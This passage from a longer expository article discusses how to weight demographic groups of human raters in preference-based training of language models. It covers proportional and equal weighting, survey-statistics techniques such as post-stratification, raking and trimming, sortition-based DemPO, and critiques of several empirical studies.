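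Proportional weights also don't guarantee proportional results. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups with opposite preferences, one of them just over half of the population. Without the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, standard training gives the larger group its preferred response every time, so a tiny shift in the groups' sizes flips the outcome. The penalty weakens this effect, as in the earlier calculation where a 51% majority received its preferred response 60% of the time.

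Kim and colleagues propose that the chance of giving a response should instead track the share of people who like it best. A rule called random dictatorship does this exactly, by picking a person at random and giving that person's favorite response. Pairwise comparisons alone don't always show how many people favor each response, so their algorithm works out which shares are compatible with the data and chooses a policy from those.

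Proportional results satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B, always giving A satisfies 80%. Giving A in 80% of answers and B in 20% satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. For a matter of tone, that reduction may be acceptable to avoid ignoring a fifth of the users. Raising the minority's weight until B wins would satisfy only 20%, so people who object to the model always giving the majority's answer have more reason to change the training method than the weights.

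### The case for counting groups equally

Some groups have claims that aren't just the sum of their members' claims. An Indigenous nation, for example, may have its own government and its own rules about who can tell certain stories. If a chatbot retells those stories, the nation has a stake in how it does so that outsiders don't have, but proportional weighting would let the outsiders decide because they far outnumber the nation's members.

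This is a good argument for some groups on some questions. It doesn't apply to people aged 30 to 50, who don't make decisions as a group and have never claimed a right to. It also doesn't show that the nation should have the same weight as every other group on whether answers should use bullet points. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), argued for special representation of oppressed or disadvantaged groups, which is narrower than equal weight for all groups. Equal-per-group weighting adjusts only for size, so it favors a small, wealthy minority as much as a small, poor one, and it does almost nothing for women, who are about half of the population. A worst-group objective at least responds to how badly a model serves a group, whatever the group's size.

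Another argument is that a group with stable, distinctive preferences may never win, whereas people on the losing side in an ordinary democracy can hope to win later. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that standard preference training puts minorities in this position because a group's influence grows with how often it appears in the data.

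They trained reward models on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, some programmed to like concise responses, some detailed ones and some technical ones. A single reward model correctly predicted 56.2% of the best-served group's choices, but only 40.3% and 41.2% of the other two groups' choices. With a separate model for each inferred type of preference, accuracy rose to 63.5%, 73.1% and 68.8%, respectively. The simulation had 20 raters of each kind, so group size can hardly explain why one group did better, and equal weights would have been almost identical to proportional ones. The experiment is better evidence that one model can't satisfy people who want opposite things, whatever their weights, than that the weights were unfair.

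Equal weights can also make a majority lose every time. If everyone in the East and West agrees on every question and everyone in the North disagrees with them, the North always loses despite having 70% of the people, because the two smaller regions have two thirds of the weight. Square-root weights would give the North 52% of the weight, so it would always win, just as it would with population-proportional weights.

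The legal scholar Lani Guinier, who wrote about permanent minorities in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), preferred taking turns. She recalled an exercise in a children's magazine in which four children vote to play tag and two vote to play hide-and-seek. Her young son answered that they would play both, first tag and then hide-and-seek. A chatbot can similarly vary its answers, or give different people different ones, without weighting the smaller group as if it were as large as the majority.

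Developers need to learn about every group, which is the last argument for equal weights. This need supports recruiting equal numbers from each group rather than weighting the groups equally, because a developer can still apply proportional weights afterwards.

Survey statisticians keep these decisions apart. Molefe and Clark's *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* describes a 2006 method by Longford for dividing a sample between areas. The method minimizes the sum of the areas' squared errors, each multiplied by the area's population to the power q, with q between 0 and 2. It can also add a term for the error of the overall average. Without that term, and if answers vary equally in every area and each area's estimate is a simple average, the best number of interviews in an area is proportional to its population to the power q/2. So q = 0 gives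 equal samples, q = 1 gives samples proportional to the square root of population, and q = 2 gives samples proportional to population. The exponent reflects how much the statistician wants to know about small areas, not how much influence their residents should have.

### Legislatures that give groups extra say

The US Senate is a well-known case of α = 0. Every state has two senators, even though California has more than 65 times Wyoming's population. In *Federalist* No. 22, Alexander Hamilton objected to the states' equal votes under the earlier Articles of Confederation, arguing that a majority of states could be a small minority of the people. *Federalist* No. 62, usually attributed to James Madison, defended the Senate as a compromise between large and small states and a recognition of the sovereignty the states had kept.

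The US Supreme Court later refused to extend this defense to other groups. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), it ruled that both chambers of a state legislature must represent people in roughly equal numbers. States had argued that they could give counties extra seats, as the Senate does for states. The court answered that the states were sovereign before they joined the union, whereas the states themselves had created the counties. Most categories in preference data resemble counties. For example, a researcher chose to divide people at age 50, and the two age groups were not independent bodies that agreed to join the dataset.

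A bill must pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives, where seats follow population. A developer could copy this by changing a model's behavior only if the new response wins under both α = 1 and α = 0. In the three-region example, neither A nor B would pass, so the rule needs a default, and whoever chooses it has a good deal of power.

The European Parliament uses an intermediate rule called degressive proportionality. A European Council decision (2023) sets two conditions: a larger country is entitled to more seats, but each of its members represents more citizens than a member from a smaller country. In the formula for weights, seats grow with population when α is above 0, and the number of people per seat, which is proportional to n_g^(1 − α), grows when α is below 1. Every value between 0 and 1 therefore meets both conditions before seats are rounded to whole numbers.

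For 2024 to 2029, Germany has 96 seats, the maximum, and Malta has six, the minimum. Germany has about 155 times Malta's population and 16 times its seats, which is the seat ratio that α = 0.55 would produce. The principle requires legislators to compromise but doesn't specify where, and the seats came out of political negotiations rather than a formula. The European Council asked the Parliament to propose an objective and lasting method by the end of 2026.

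Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, gave a reason in 1946 for choosing exactly α = 0.5. He considered an assembly where each group's delegation votes as a bloc. A member of a group can affect the delegation's vote only if the other members are evenly split. If everyone votes like a fair coin toss, the chance of this in a group of n people is about √(2/(πn)), or 3.0% in the North with its 700 people and 8.0% in the West with its 100. A person's power within the group shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If the delegation's power in the assembly grows with that square root, the two effects cancel and every person has the same chance of deciding the outcome.

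The result assumes that each person's vote is like a coin toss, but 60% of people in the North prefer A, which lowers the chance of an even split from 3 in 100 to about 2 in 100 million. It also assumes that a delegation's power is proportional to its weight, which isn't always true. With square-root weights, the North has 52% of the total weight and decides every vote by itself, so the other two regions have no power. In 2004, two academics at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków tried to fix this problem by proposing that the Council of the European Union combine square-root weights with a passing threshold above half.

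Ordinary preference training doesn't have the bloc votes that Penrose assumed. The North's 420 choices for A and 280 for B enter the loss separately, and each person moves the average by W_g/n_g. Everyone has equal influence on the average only at α = 1. Penrose's reasoning would be more relevant if a developer reduced each group to its most common answer, as Zhao and colleagues did. With square-root weights, A would then win with 52%, whereas averaging the individual choices with the same weights gives A only 45.7%.

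Proportional weights are therefore the better default for a model that gives everyone the same answer, once the data are corrected for recruitment and for some people rating more than others. A developer who wants to use other weights should name the group, the questions on which it gets extra weight and the reason before seeing which response wins. In the three-region case, publishing the results for both α = 1 and α = 0 would show readers that whether A wins depends on the weighting rule.

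## Applying the weights in training

A rule such as α = 1 sets each group's total weight. Training uses individual comparisons, so the developer still has to convert these totals into a weight for each comparison.

### One voice per rater

Busy raters would otherwise count for more than everyone else, so the developer equalizes the raters first. If rater i supplied N_i comparisons, the developer averages the loss over them to get L_i, and then combines the raters:

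L = Σ_i w_i L_i / Σ_i w_i

Here w_i is the rater's weight, so each comparison from that rater has a weight of w_i / N_i. In the earlier example where everyone in the East answered five comparisons, dividing by N_i brings the region's weight back from 0.56 to 0.20.

Ties, which left some PRISM raters with fewer comparisons, can be more common in one group than in another. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and pick the better one or declare a tie. When asked which model handled the task better, people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie 32% of the time, compared with 39% for people over 55. Without normalization, a developer who drops the ties would give an older rater about 10% less weight than a younger one.

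Weighting raters equally means that someone who made one comparison counts as much as someone who made a hundred, even though a single comparison is a poor guide to a person's preferences. Requiring a minimum number of comparisons per rater reduces this problem.

### From population shares to weights

For population-proportional weights, w_i is population share divided by sample share, the correction described earlier. Statisticians call this post-stratification because the sorting into groups (strata) happens after the sample is complete. For equal-per-group weights, the developer replaces the population share with 1 divided by the number of groups.

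Suppose a developer recruits 500 raters from each of two groups, which make up 90% and 10% of the population. Raters in the large group get a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and raters in the small group get 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

*balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a paper on weighting software from Meta, gives two conditions for such weights to work. Everyone in the population must have had some chance of taking part, and among people with the same recorded attributes, the decision to take part must not depend on the answers they would give. If older people who dislike chatbots turn the study down, raising the weight of the older people who accepted only amplifies the views of those who like them.

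### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it leans on fewer people. The usual measure is a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *weightflow* (2026), a paper on another weighting tool, gives in this form:

design effect = n Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)², and n_eff = n / design effect

The effective sample size n_eff is the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 500 × 3.24 + 500 × 0.04 = 1,640. The design effect is 1.64, so the 1,000 raters give the same precision as about 610 equally weighted raters.

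The loss depends on how far the weighting rule departs from the way the developer recruited.

| Raters recruited (large group, small group) | Weighting | Weight per rater (large, small) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500 | Proportional | 1.8, 0.2 | 610 |
| 500, 500 | Equal per group | 1, 1 | 1,000 |
| 900, 100 | Proportional | 1, 1 | 1,000 |
| 900, 100 | Equal per group | 0.56, 5 | 360 |

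As with the sample of 90 raters, recruiting equal numbers and then weighting proportionally reduces overall precision somewhat but improves the estimate for the small group. Applying equal weights to a proportional sample reduces overall precision the most, because 100 people then determine half of the result.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, as Sarig and colleagues note. It should be applied to raters rather than comparisons, because 50 clicks by one person aren't 50 independent opinions. A group with no raters has no weights, so its absence doesn't lower the effective sample size that the formula gives. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), a paper on measuring how well survey samples match populations, corrects the formula for such gaps.

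### Raking when only the totals are known

Post-stratification on age and gender together requires the population share of each combination, such as older women. Developers often know only the overall shares of women and of older people. Raking uses those shares to adjust the weights to match the first attribute, then the second, which slightly disturbs the match on the first. It repeats both steps until the changes are negligible.

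Suppose the population has 25% in each of the four combinations of gender and age, but the developer knows only that half are women and half are older. A pool of 100 raters has 50 women, but 70 of the raters are younger. The first adjustment for age multiplies the weights of younger raters by 0.71 and older raters by 1.67, which leaves women with 45% of the total weight. A few more rounds of adjusting for gender and age bring women and older raters each to 50%.

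| | Raters | Share of weight after raking | Share of population | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 40 | 31% | 25% | 0.78 |
| Older women | 10 | 19% | 25% | 1.90 |
| Younger men | 30 | 19% | 25% | 0.63 |
| Older men | 20 | 31% | 25% | 1.55 |

Both totals are now right, but older women still have only 19% of the weight. Raking keeps the sample's association between age and gender, and most of the older raters in the sample are men. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raked weights to draw conclusions about a subgroup when the combined shares are available.

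Pollsters take a middle course, weighting on some attributes in pairs and others singly. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a June survey of 3,488 Americans lists targets for pairs such as age with gender and race with education, and for single attributes such as religion. It also matches the sample to the turnout and result of the 2024 presidential election. Pew had recruited extra Asian Americans to study them more closely, and the weights return them to their share of the population. The margin of error of 1.8 points corresponds to an effective sample of about 3,000, so the weighting reduced precision only slightly. But the response rate was 3% after counting refusals at every stage, and weighting cannot establish whether the other 97% would have answered similarly.

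### Trimming

When a group is badly underrepresented, its few raters get very large weights, which reduces the effective sample size. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 raters belong to a group that makes up 10% of the population. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 10, everyone else gets 0.91, and the effective sample size drops from 1,000 to 550.

Trimming caps the weights. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size to about 845 but cuts the group's share of the total weight from 10% to 5.3%. If 30% of the group and 60% of everyone else prefer response A, the true overall figure is 57%, and the trimmed estimate averages 58.4%. Trimming reduces the random error from about 2.1 points to 1.7, but it adds a bias of 1.4 points, which cancels the gain.

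Choosing a cap on the weights takes judgment. Pew trims at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the weights, while *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) set a maximum of 10 and acknowledged that this adds bias. A cap needs more scrutiny in preference data than in an ordinary poll because it reduces the influence of the very groups that recruitment underrepresented. A developer should report each group's total weight before and after trimming.

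### Weights inside a training batch

A training program updates the model after each small batch of comparisons. If it simply multiplied each loss by its weight, a batch that happened to contain many heavily weighted raters would produce an outsized update. Sana and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the total weight in the batch:

batch loss = Σ_b ω_b × loss_b / Σ_b ω_b, where ω_b = w_i / N_i for the rater i who made comparison b

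Multiplying every weight by ten now changes nothing, and updates stay about as large as in unweighted training.

Dividing within the batch slightly distorts the weights, and the distortion grows as batches shrink. If the two groups with weights of 1.8 and 0.2 each supply half of the comparisons, the large group should have 90% of the influence. In batches of two, a quarter of the batches contain only the small group, which then has all the influence however low its weight, and the large group's average share falls to 70%. In batches of 32, its share is about 89.5%, which is close enough. Sana and colleagues point out that the full objective is equivalent to picking a rater with probability proportional to w_i, then picking one of that rater's comparisons at random. Building batches this way, with no further weights, avoids the distortion.

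The weights may also lose their effect as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training but mattered less with each pass over the data, provided the network could fit every training example. Once a model ranks a comparison correctly by a wide margin, the loss on that comparison is near zero, so even a large weight has little effect. Some other training settings, such as a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the weights' influence.

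Their experiments didn't use preference data, but the same reasoning suggests when weights might lose their effect there. If two raters disagree about the same pair of responses, no model can match both, so the weights continue to affect which response it favors. In PRISM, where each prompt has a single rater, a large model could in principle memorize everyone's choices, and the weights would then have very little effect. Training for only a few passes over the data and using prompts that several groups have rated are sensible precautions.

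### Democratic Preference Optimization

Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), which Sana and colleagues published in February 2026, takes its weights from sortition, the selection of representatives by lot. Organizers of citizens' assemblies invite thousands of people at random, but the people who volunteer are not representative. For example, too many of them are graduates. The organizers therefore set quotas and draw a panel from the volunteers that meets those quotas.

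DemPO applies this to the 1,394 PRISM raters who supplied usable comparisons. The target population was American adults, with quotas for seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a category that made up half of the population could make up between 45% and 55% of the panel. "Other" and "Prefer not to say" had no quotas. The largest panel that met all these conditions had 145 members.

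Many different panels can satisfy a set of quotas, and the choice among them determines who has a real chance of serving. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXIMIN, an algorithm that finds a lottery over whole panels that makes the lowest selection probability of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Listing every possible panel would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the panel that would improve the lottery most, and repeats until no panel would improve it.

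In one of ten real assemblies studied, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance of selection would have been 6.4%. The previous algorithm gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03% or less, whereas LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

Sana and colleagues derive two training methods from the lottery. The Hard Panel method draws a single panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps the whole pool and sets each rater's weight w_i to q_i, the probability that the lottery selects that rater. Both methods first average within each rater.

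An identity connects the two. If the panel has k members, the Hard Panel loss is the sum of its members' L_i divided by k. Rater i is on the panel with probability q_i, so over many draws

average Hard Panel loss = (1/k) Σ_i q_i L_i

Every panel has k members, so the q_i add up to k and the right-hand side is the Soft Panel loss. If a pool has one woman and three men, and the panel needs one woman and one man, the woman always serves and each man serves a third of the time. She therefore counts three times as much as each man in the Soft Panel. Post-stratification to a population that is half women gives the same ratio, with weights of 2 for the woman and 0.67 for each man.

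Because selection probabilities cannot exceed 1, using them as weights prevents any PRISM rater from counting for more than 9.6 times the average (1,394/145). By Kish's formula, the Soft Panel's effective sample size is at least 145, the size of the Hard Panel, and it is larger if some raters have a selection probability strictly between 0 and 1.

### Results on Llama

The researchers trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, using preferences from the Hard Panel, the Soft Panel, all PRISM raters, and the 230 raters in PRISM's own US sample. They tested the results against the constitution that Huang and colleagues had developed with the American public. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses. The four trained models and the original Llama answered all 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question by how well they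 fitted the clause, repeating the ranking five times with the answers in a new order each time.

| Comparison | Share won by the first model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel against all raters | 61.8% | 60.2% to 63.4% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's US sample | 57.6% | 56.1% to 59.2% |
| Soft Panel against all raters | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% |

The order was the same for Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the Soft Panel's lead over the full pool grew with model size. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative data move a model towards the values of a representative public.

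The identity gives a reason to doubt that demographics explain most of this difference. The Hard and Soft Panels use the same lottery to target the same population, so they should perform about equally well if representation explained most of the difference. The Hard Panel's answers beat an average of 2.46 of their four rivals, compared with 2.01 for the Soft Panel and 1.93 for the full pool. The gap between the two panels is about six times the gap between the Soft Panel and the full pool.

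Something other than the demographic target must explain that gap, and it could be chance. The researchers drew only one Hard Panel and computed their intervals by resampling the judge's rankings, so the intervals don't include variation between panels.

The models also differed in how often they repeated their training data. Every model received the same number of updates, which meant two passes over the full 57,750 comparisons, about 12 over the US sample, and about 20 over the Hard Panel's 5,737. Both models trained on these small subsets beat both models trained on the full data. Because the small datasets had changed the model more, the researchers repeated the test with shorter training to even this out. The order held and the gaps shrank slightly, but the Hard Panel's model still made about 12 passes. The experiment did not include a model trained in the same way on a random panel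 of 145 raters chosen without quotas, which would have separated the effect of a small dataset from the effect of representation.

The Soft Panel's two-point lead is the cleaner test of weighting because both models were trained on the same comparisons. But the weights may not be the only difference between them. The paper describes adjusting for the number of comparisons per rater only for the Hard and Soft Panels, and it lists the full pool as "unweighted". If the baseline averaged all comparisons equally, some or all of the two points could come from reducing the influence of the raters who made the most comparisons. Training on the full pool with w_i = 1 and division by N_i would show how much of the lead comes from this adjustment.

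The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the British one. It still beat PRISM's US sample on a constitution written by Americans, which is hard to explain by better representation of Americans. Each quota covered one trait at a time, so the quotas didn't guarantee that the panel would include people with any particular combination of traits, such as older Black women.

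The judge's five rankings of the same answers agreed well, which shows that it is consistent but not that Americans would agree with it. It picked the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, a mild preference but large enough to matter for a two-point lead if the Soft Panel's answers tended to be longer. The constitution is also an odd standard to use, because Huang and colleagues kept only statements with broad support in both of their opinion groups, and changing the groups' weights should matter least on those questions.

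The conference version of the paper has a more modest title, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, and presents the method as "representativeness-aware".

### Other tests of reweighting

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested post-stratification on classifiers that detect offensive language. The method copies the labels of underrepresented annotators until the groups' proportions match those in the population, which has the same effect as giving those labels a higher weight.

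The researchers simulated a population in which half of the people were quick to find tweets offensive and half were slow to. The representative dataset had six labels from each group for each of 3,000 tweets. The skewed dataset had six labels per tweet from the slow group but only three from the quick group, and the corrected dataset used those three twice. The researchers measured how far each classifier's predicted probability was from the share of annotators who had called the tweet offensive. This error grew with the difference between the groups when the data was skewed, but stayed about as low with corrected data as with representative data.

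Accuracy on the yes-or-no label hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only that would have missed both the harm and the improvement from the correction. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction had no clear overall benefit, though there were signs of one on tweets that divided the annotators. The simulation also favors the method because all the disagreement between the two groups follows the category used for weighting, whereas real demographic categories don't account for disagreement so completely.

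Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, tested harder conditions with real data. They trained models only on students, only on residents of the state of Thuringia, or only on unemployed people, then used them to predict how Germans had voted in 2017. Reweighting these samples to resemble the electorate gave mixed results for conventional statistical models, helping one of them in some tests. Language models fine-tuned on the unweighted student and Thuringian samples generally did better, apparently because their earlier training had already captured something about how other Germans vote.

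Sarig and colleagues' conditions would predict this. A sample of students contains hardly any pensioners to weight up, and the few older students in it may not vote like other people their age. Neither study trained a model on preferences, so their results apply to chatbots only indirectly. Together with the Soft Panel's result, the two studies suggest that weights make a modest difference when every group is present and the categories capture the disagreement, but are unreliable otherwise.

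Weights can also correct an evaluation after training is over. Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from 22 demographic groups to rank 28 models, then adjusted the ranking to census data. Their statistical model gives each chatbot a base score, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. The score for the population is

base score + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnic adjustment + average political adjustment)

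where each average uses the groups' population shares. This needs only single-attribute totals, but it assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. A pattern like the one in the GRASP safety ratings, where White men and White women diverged, would be invisible to it.

Chatbot rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. A leaderboard built mostly on young volunteers would therefore have overrated it.

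## Making sure small groups are represented

A proportional sample of 1,500 people has about 15 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. With so few people, the 95% margin of error for the share of the group preferring response A is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.25

or 25 percentage points. A result of 50% is therefore compatible with true support of anywhere from 25% to 75%. Even if 60% of the group prefers A, a random 15 of its members will show a majority for B about one time in five. And 15 is only the average: about 7% of such samples would have fewer than ten members of the group.

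The margin of error depends on how many members of a group the developer asks, and hardly at all on the group's size. A margin of ten points requires 96 people, whether the group has a hundred thousand members or a hundred million. But if the group makes up 1 percent of users, a proportional sample would need 9,600 raters to include 96 of its members.

### Recruiting more and weighting down

Oversampling is cheaper. The developer recruits more members of the group than its population share calls for, then gives each of their responses less weight so that the overall result still reflects the population. In this example, the total stays at 1,500.

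| | Proportional sample | Oversample |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 15 | 150 |
| Everyone else | 1,485 | 1,350 |
| Weight per member | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight per other rater | 1 | 1.1 |
| Margin for the group | 25 points | 8 points |
| Margin for the population | 2.5 points | 2.6 points |

The estimate for the group improves greatly, and the overall estimate gets only slightly worse because the effective sample size falls from 1,500 to about 1,376. Pew Research Center applied the same logic when it had to cut a survey of 8,512 Americans to 6,700 for an experiment with an expensive AI model. It kept every non-Hispanic Asian respondent, drew the others at random in proportion to their survey weights, and then reweighted the smaller sample to match the population.

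Covering dozens of small groups takes even more raters. Sampling 150 people from each of 40 groups requires 6,000 raters, and a developer who also wants to compare the old and young members of each group has only 75 of each, if they are evenly split.

### Borrowing from other groups

A multilevel model makes better use of a few raters by combining their answers with what other groups' answers would predict:

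estimate for group g = λ_g × (share in the group's own sample) + (1 − λ_g) × (share predicted from other groups)

λ_g = n_g / (n_g + σ²/τ²)

Here n_g is the number of raters in the group, σ² measures how much individuals in a group differ from one another, and τ² measures how much the groups' true shares differ from the predictions. A group's own answers count more when it has more raters.

Suppose groups typically differ from their predictions by ten percentage points, so τ² is 0.01. Suppose also that σ² is 0.25, the highest value for a yes-or-no choice. With 15 raters, λ is 15/(15 + 25), or 0.375. If 12 of the 15 prefer A and the prediction based on the other groups is 50%, the estimate is 61% instead of the raw 80%. With 150 raters and the same raw result, it would be 76%.

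With 15 raters per group, this reduces the typical error, averaged over many groups, from about 13 points to 8. But the estimate for a group whose true figure is 80% will be 19 points too low on average. The model can't distinguish an unusual group from an unlucky sample, so its estimates are least accurate for the groups with the most distinctive preferences.

Better predictions reduce this problem. For older women in the West, a model can start from the overall average and add separate adjustments for region, age and gender. It learns each adjustment from far more people than the few older Western women in the sample. It can then weight its prediction for each combination of region, age and gender by that combination's share of the census population. Statisticians call this multilevel regression and post-stratification. Adding only these separate adjustments misses any pattern specific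 to one combination. The developer can add terms for such patterns, but needs raters from that combination to estimate them.

### A group can be present and still not matter

Oversampling and multilevel models tell a developer what a small group wants. They don't make a single averaged model respond to it.

Suppose everyone in the 1% group prefers B, and 60% of everyone else prefers A. Including the group lowers overall support for A from 60% to 59.4%. With the same training penalty as before (β = 0.1) and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, a perfectly optimized model gives A in 97.8% of answers instead of 98.3%. The result is the same whether the developer recruited 15 members of the group or 150 and weighted them down to 1%.

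A small group has more influence on subjects that few other people ask about. A reward model scores responses to a particular prompt, so if most of the comparisons about a certain religious festival come from people who celebrate it, they will largely decide how the model talks about it. Kirk and colleagues checked whether different groups in PRISM asked about different subjects. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary participants raised gender more often than men. But 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them. For example, the cluster about whether God exists had seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People who asked nearly the same thing still preferred different answers, so most disagreements in PRISM were about subjects that different groups had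 in common, where larger groups have more influence.

### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

PRISM also allowed a direct test of how the choice of raters affects everyone else. The 21 models it tested in 2023 are long out of date, but the experiment is still one of the clearest on this question.

Kirk and colleagues had panels of raters choose a model that everyone in the population then had to use. Each panel chose the model its members had rated highest on average. There were seven kinds of panel. Four were random draws of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the census-matched sample, and the other three were made up of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers drew many panels of each kind, separately for the United States and the United Kingdom.

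The researchers then measured how well the chosen model served four populations: everyone, people who weren't men, people who weren't white, and people under 45. One measure of welfare was the model's average rating on PRISM's scale from 1 to 100. The other was how often people who were shown the model's response to their opening message rated it highest.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that served people worse. Panels drawn from one group also tended to lower the welfare of people outside it. For example, panels of 100 men led to lower welfare across the US population than panels of 100 representative raters. The representative panels were at least as likely as the all-male panels to reach any given level of welfare.

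The panels of 100 white raters were an exception. By the same strict standard, they appeared to do better than representative panels for the US population as a whole, although they did worse for non-white Americans.

Sampling noise offers a plausible explanation. Consider two invented models in a population that is 70% white.

| Average rating | White people | Non-white people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
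| Model X | 72 | 62 | 69.0 |
| Model Y | 68 | 66 | 67.4 |

Model X is better for the population by 1.6 points on average. Its lead among white people is 4 points, which is easier to detect. If the gap between a person's two ratings typically varies by 25 points, a panel of 100 white raters will pick X about 95% of the time. A representative panel of 100 will pick it only about 74% of the time, because its non-white members' opposite preference reduces the lead. The population's average rating of the chosen model is then 68.9 with white panels and 68.6 with representative ones. Among non-white people, the average is 62.2 with white panels and 63.1 with representative ones.

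In this example, non-white people benefit from representative panels only because those panels sometimes fail to pick X, the better model for the average person. A representative panel of 10,000 would pick X almost every time, leaving non-white people as badly off as under the white panels. A larger representative sample more reliably finds the best model for the average person, but that model can still be the worse one for a minority.

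Even the US model with the highest score on the second measure came top in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, competing against at most three other models. Preferences also differed by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of that movement is probably noise, as in the random groups of 100 described earlier.

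### Which groups reward models match

More recent work examines reward models directly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models from 2023 on 493 questions from Pew surveys, with answers from 60 groups of Americans. The reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and the study turned the scores into shares:

share for answer c = e^(r_c) / Σ e^(r)

It then measured how far these shares were from each group's real answers and ranked the groups by how closely the reward model matched them.

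The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 and people whose party was "Other" also ranked well. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked worst. The order was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would be identical rankings). The correlation was highest for income, at 0.91, and near zero for US citizenship, at 0.05. Telling the models which group to represent didn't remove the bias.

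The conversion from rewards to shares may explain part of this ranking. Doubling every reward makes the shares more extreme without changing the order of the answers. A reward model whose scores are close together produces nearly even shares, so it will seem to match groups whose members give varied answers and to misrepresent groups that are nearly unanimous. The study is weaker evidence that reward models were trained mostly on low-income Southerners than that they resemble some groups more than others.

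The simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues is even weaker evidence. In it, pooled training served one of three equally large groups better than the other two, but the pooled reward model predicted only 46.9% of choices correctly overall, which is worse than guessing. The test set had only about 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 11 points and the exact gaps between groups are unreliable.

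### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a developer can let them depend on how training is going. The worst-group objective, which Ramesh and colleagues applied to preference data in 2024, looks for the model that makes the highest group loss as low as possible:

minimize over models: max_g L_g

After each training step, the program multiplies each group's weight, W_g, by e^(ηL_g), where η sets how fast the weights change, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1.

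In the three-region example, the worst-group objective produces a tie between A and B. If the reward gap favors A at all, the East and West have the highest loss, and if it favors B, the North does. Training therefore settles at a gap of zero, where the North has two thirds of the weight and every region has a loss of 0.69. Population-proportional weights favored A slightly and equal weights favored B, so the worst-group objective gives a third result, which does not depend on group sizes.

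Minimizing the highest group loss can keep a model indifferent even when most groups have a clear preference. Suppose 90% of people in three regions prefer A, while a fourth region is evenly divided. The fourth region's loss is lowest when the model is indifferent, and any reward gap in favor of A would make it the region with the highest loss, so the objective keeps the model indifferent. A better objective minimizes the largest difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve for that group. In this example, it would set a reward gap of about 0.9 in favor of A.

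Noise is another risk, because a group with 15 raters may have the highest loss by chance and dominate training. The result also depends on which groups the developer lists, since dividing them more finely can change which one is worst off.

### Sharing out the answers

Population-proportional alignment, the method of Kim and colleagues described earlier, needs no group labels, because it infers from ordinary comparisons how many people like each response best. The inference uses a simple limit. Anyone whose favorite is response y would choose it over every alternative, so the share of people who like y best can't be larger than its weakest result against any other response:

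u(y) = min over other responses y′ of P(y beats y′)

The model then gives each response with probability u(y) / Σ u.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 30% rank them B, A, C, and 10% rank them C, B, A. When people compare the responses in pairs, the lowest share preferring each one is 60% for A, 40% for B (against A) and 10% for C. The model gives each response in proportion to these shares, which add up to 110%, so it gives A in 55% of answers, B in 36% and C in 9%. This is fairly close to the true shares of first choices, which are 60%, 30% and 10%. The method needs only the comparisons, so nobody has to say which group they belong to.

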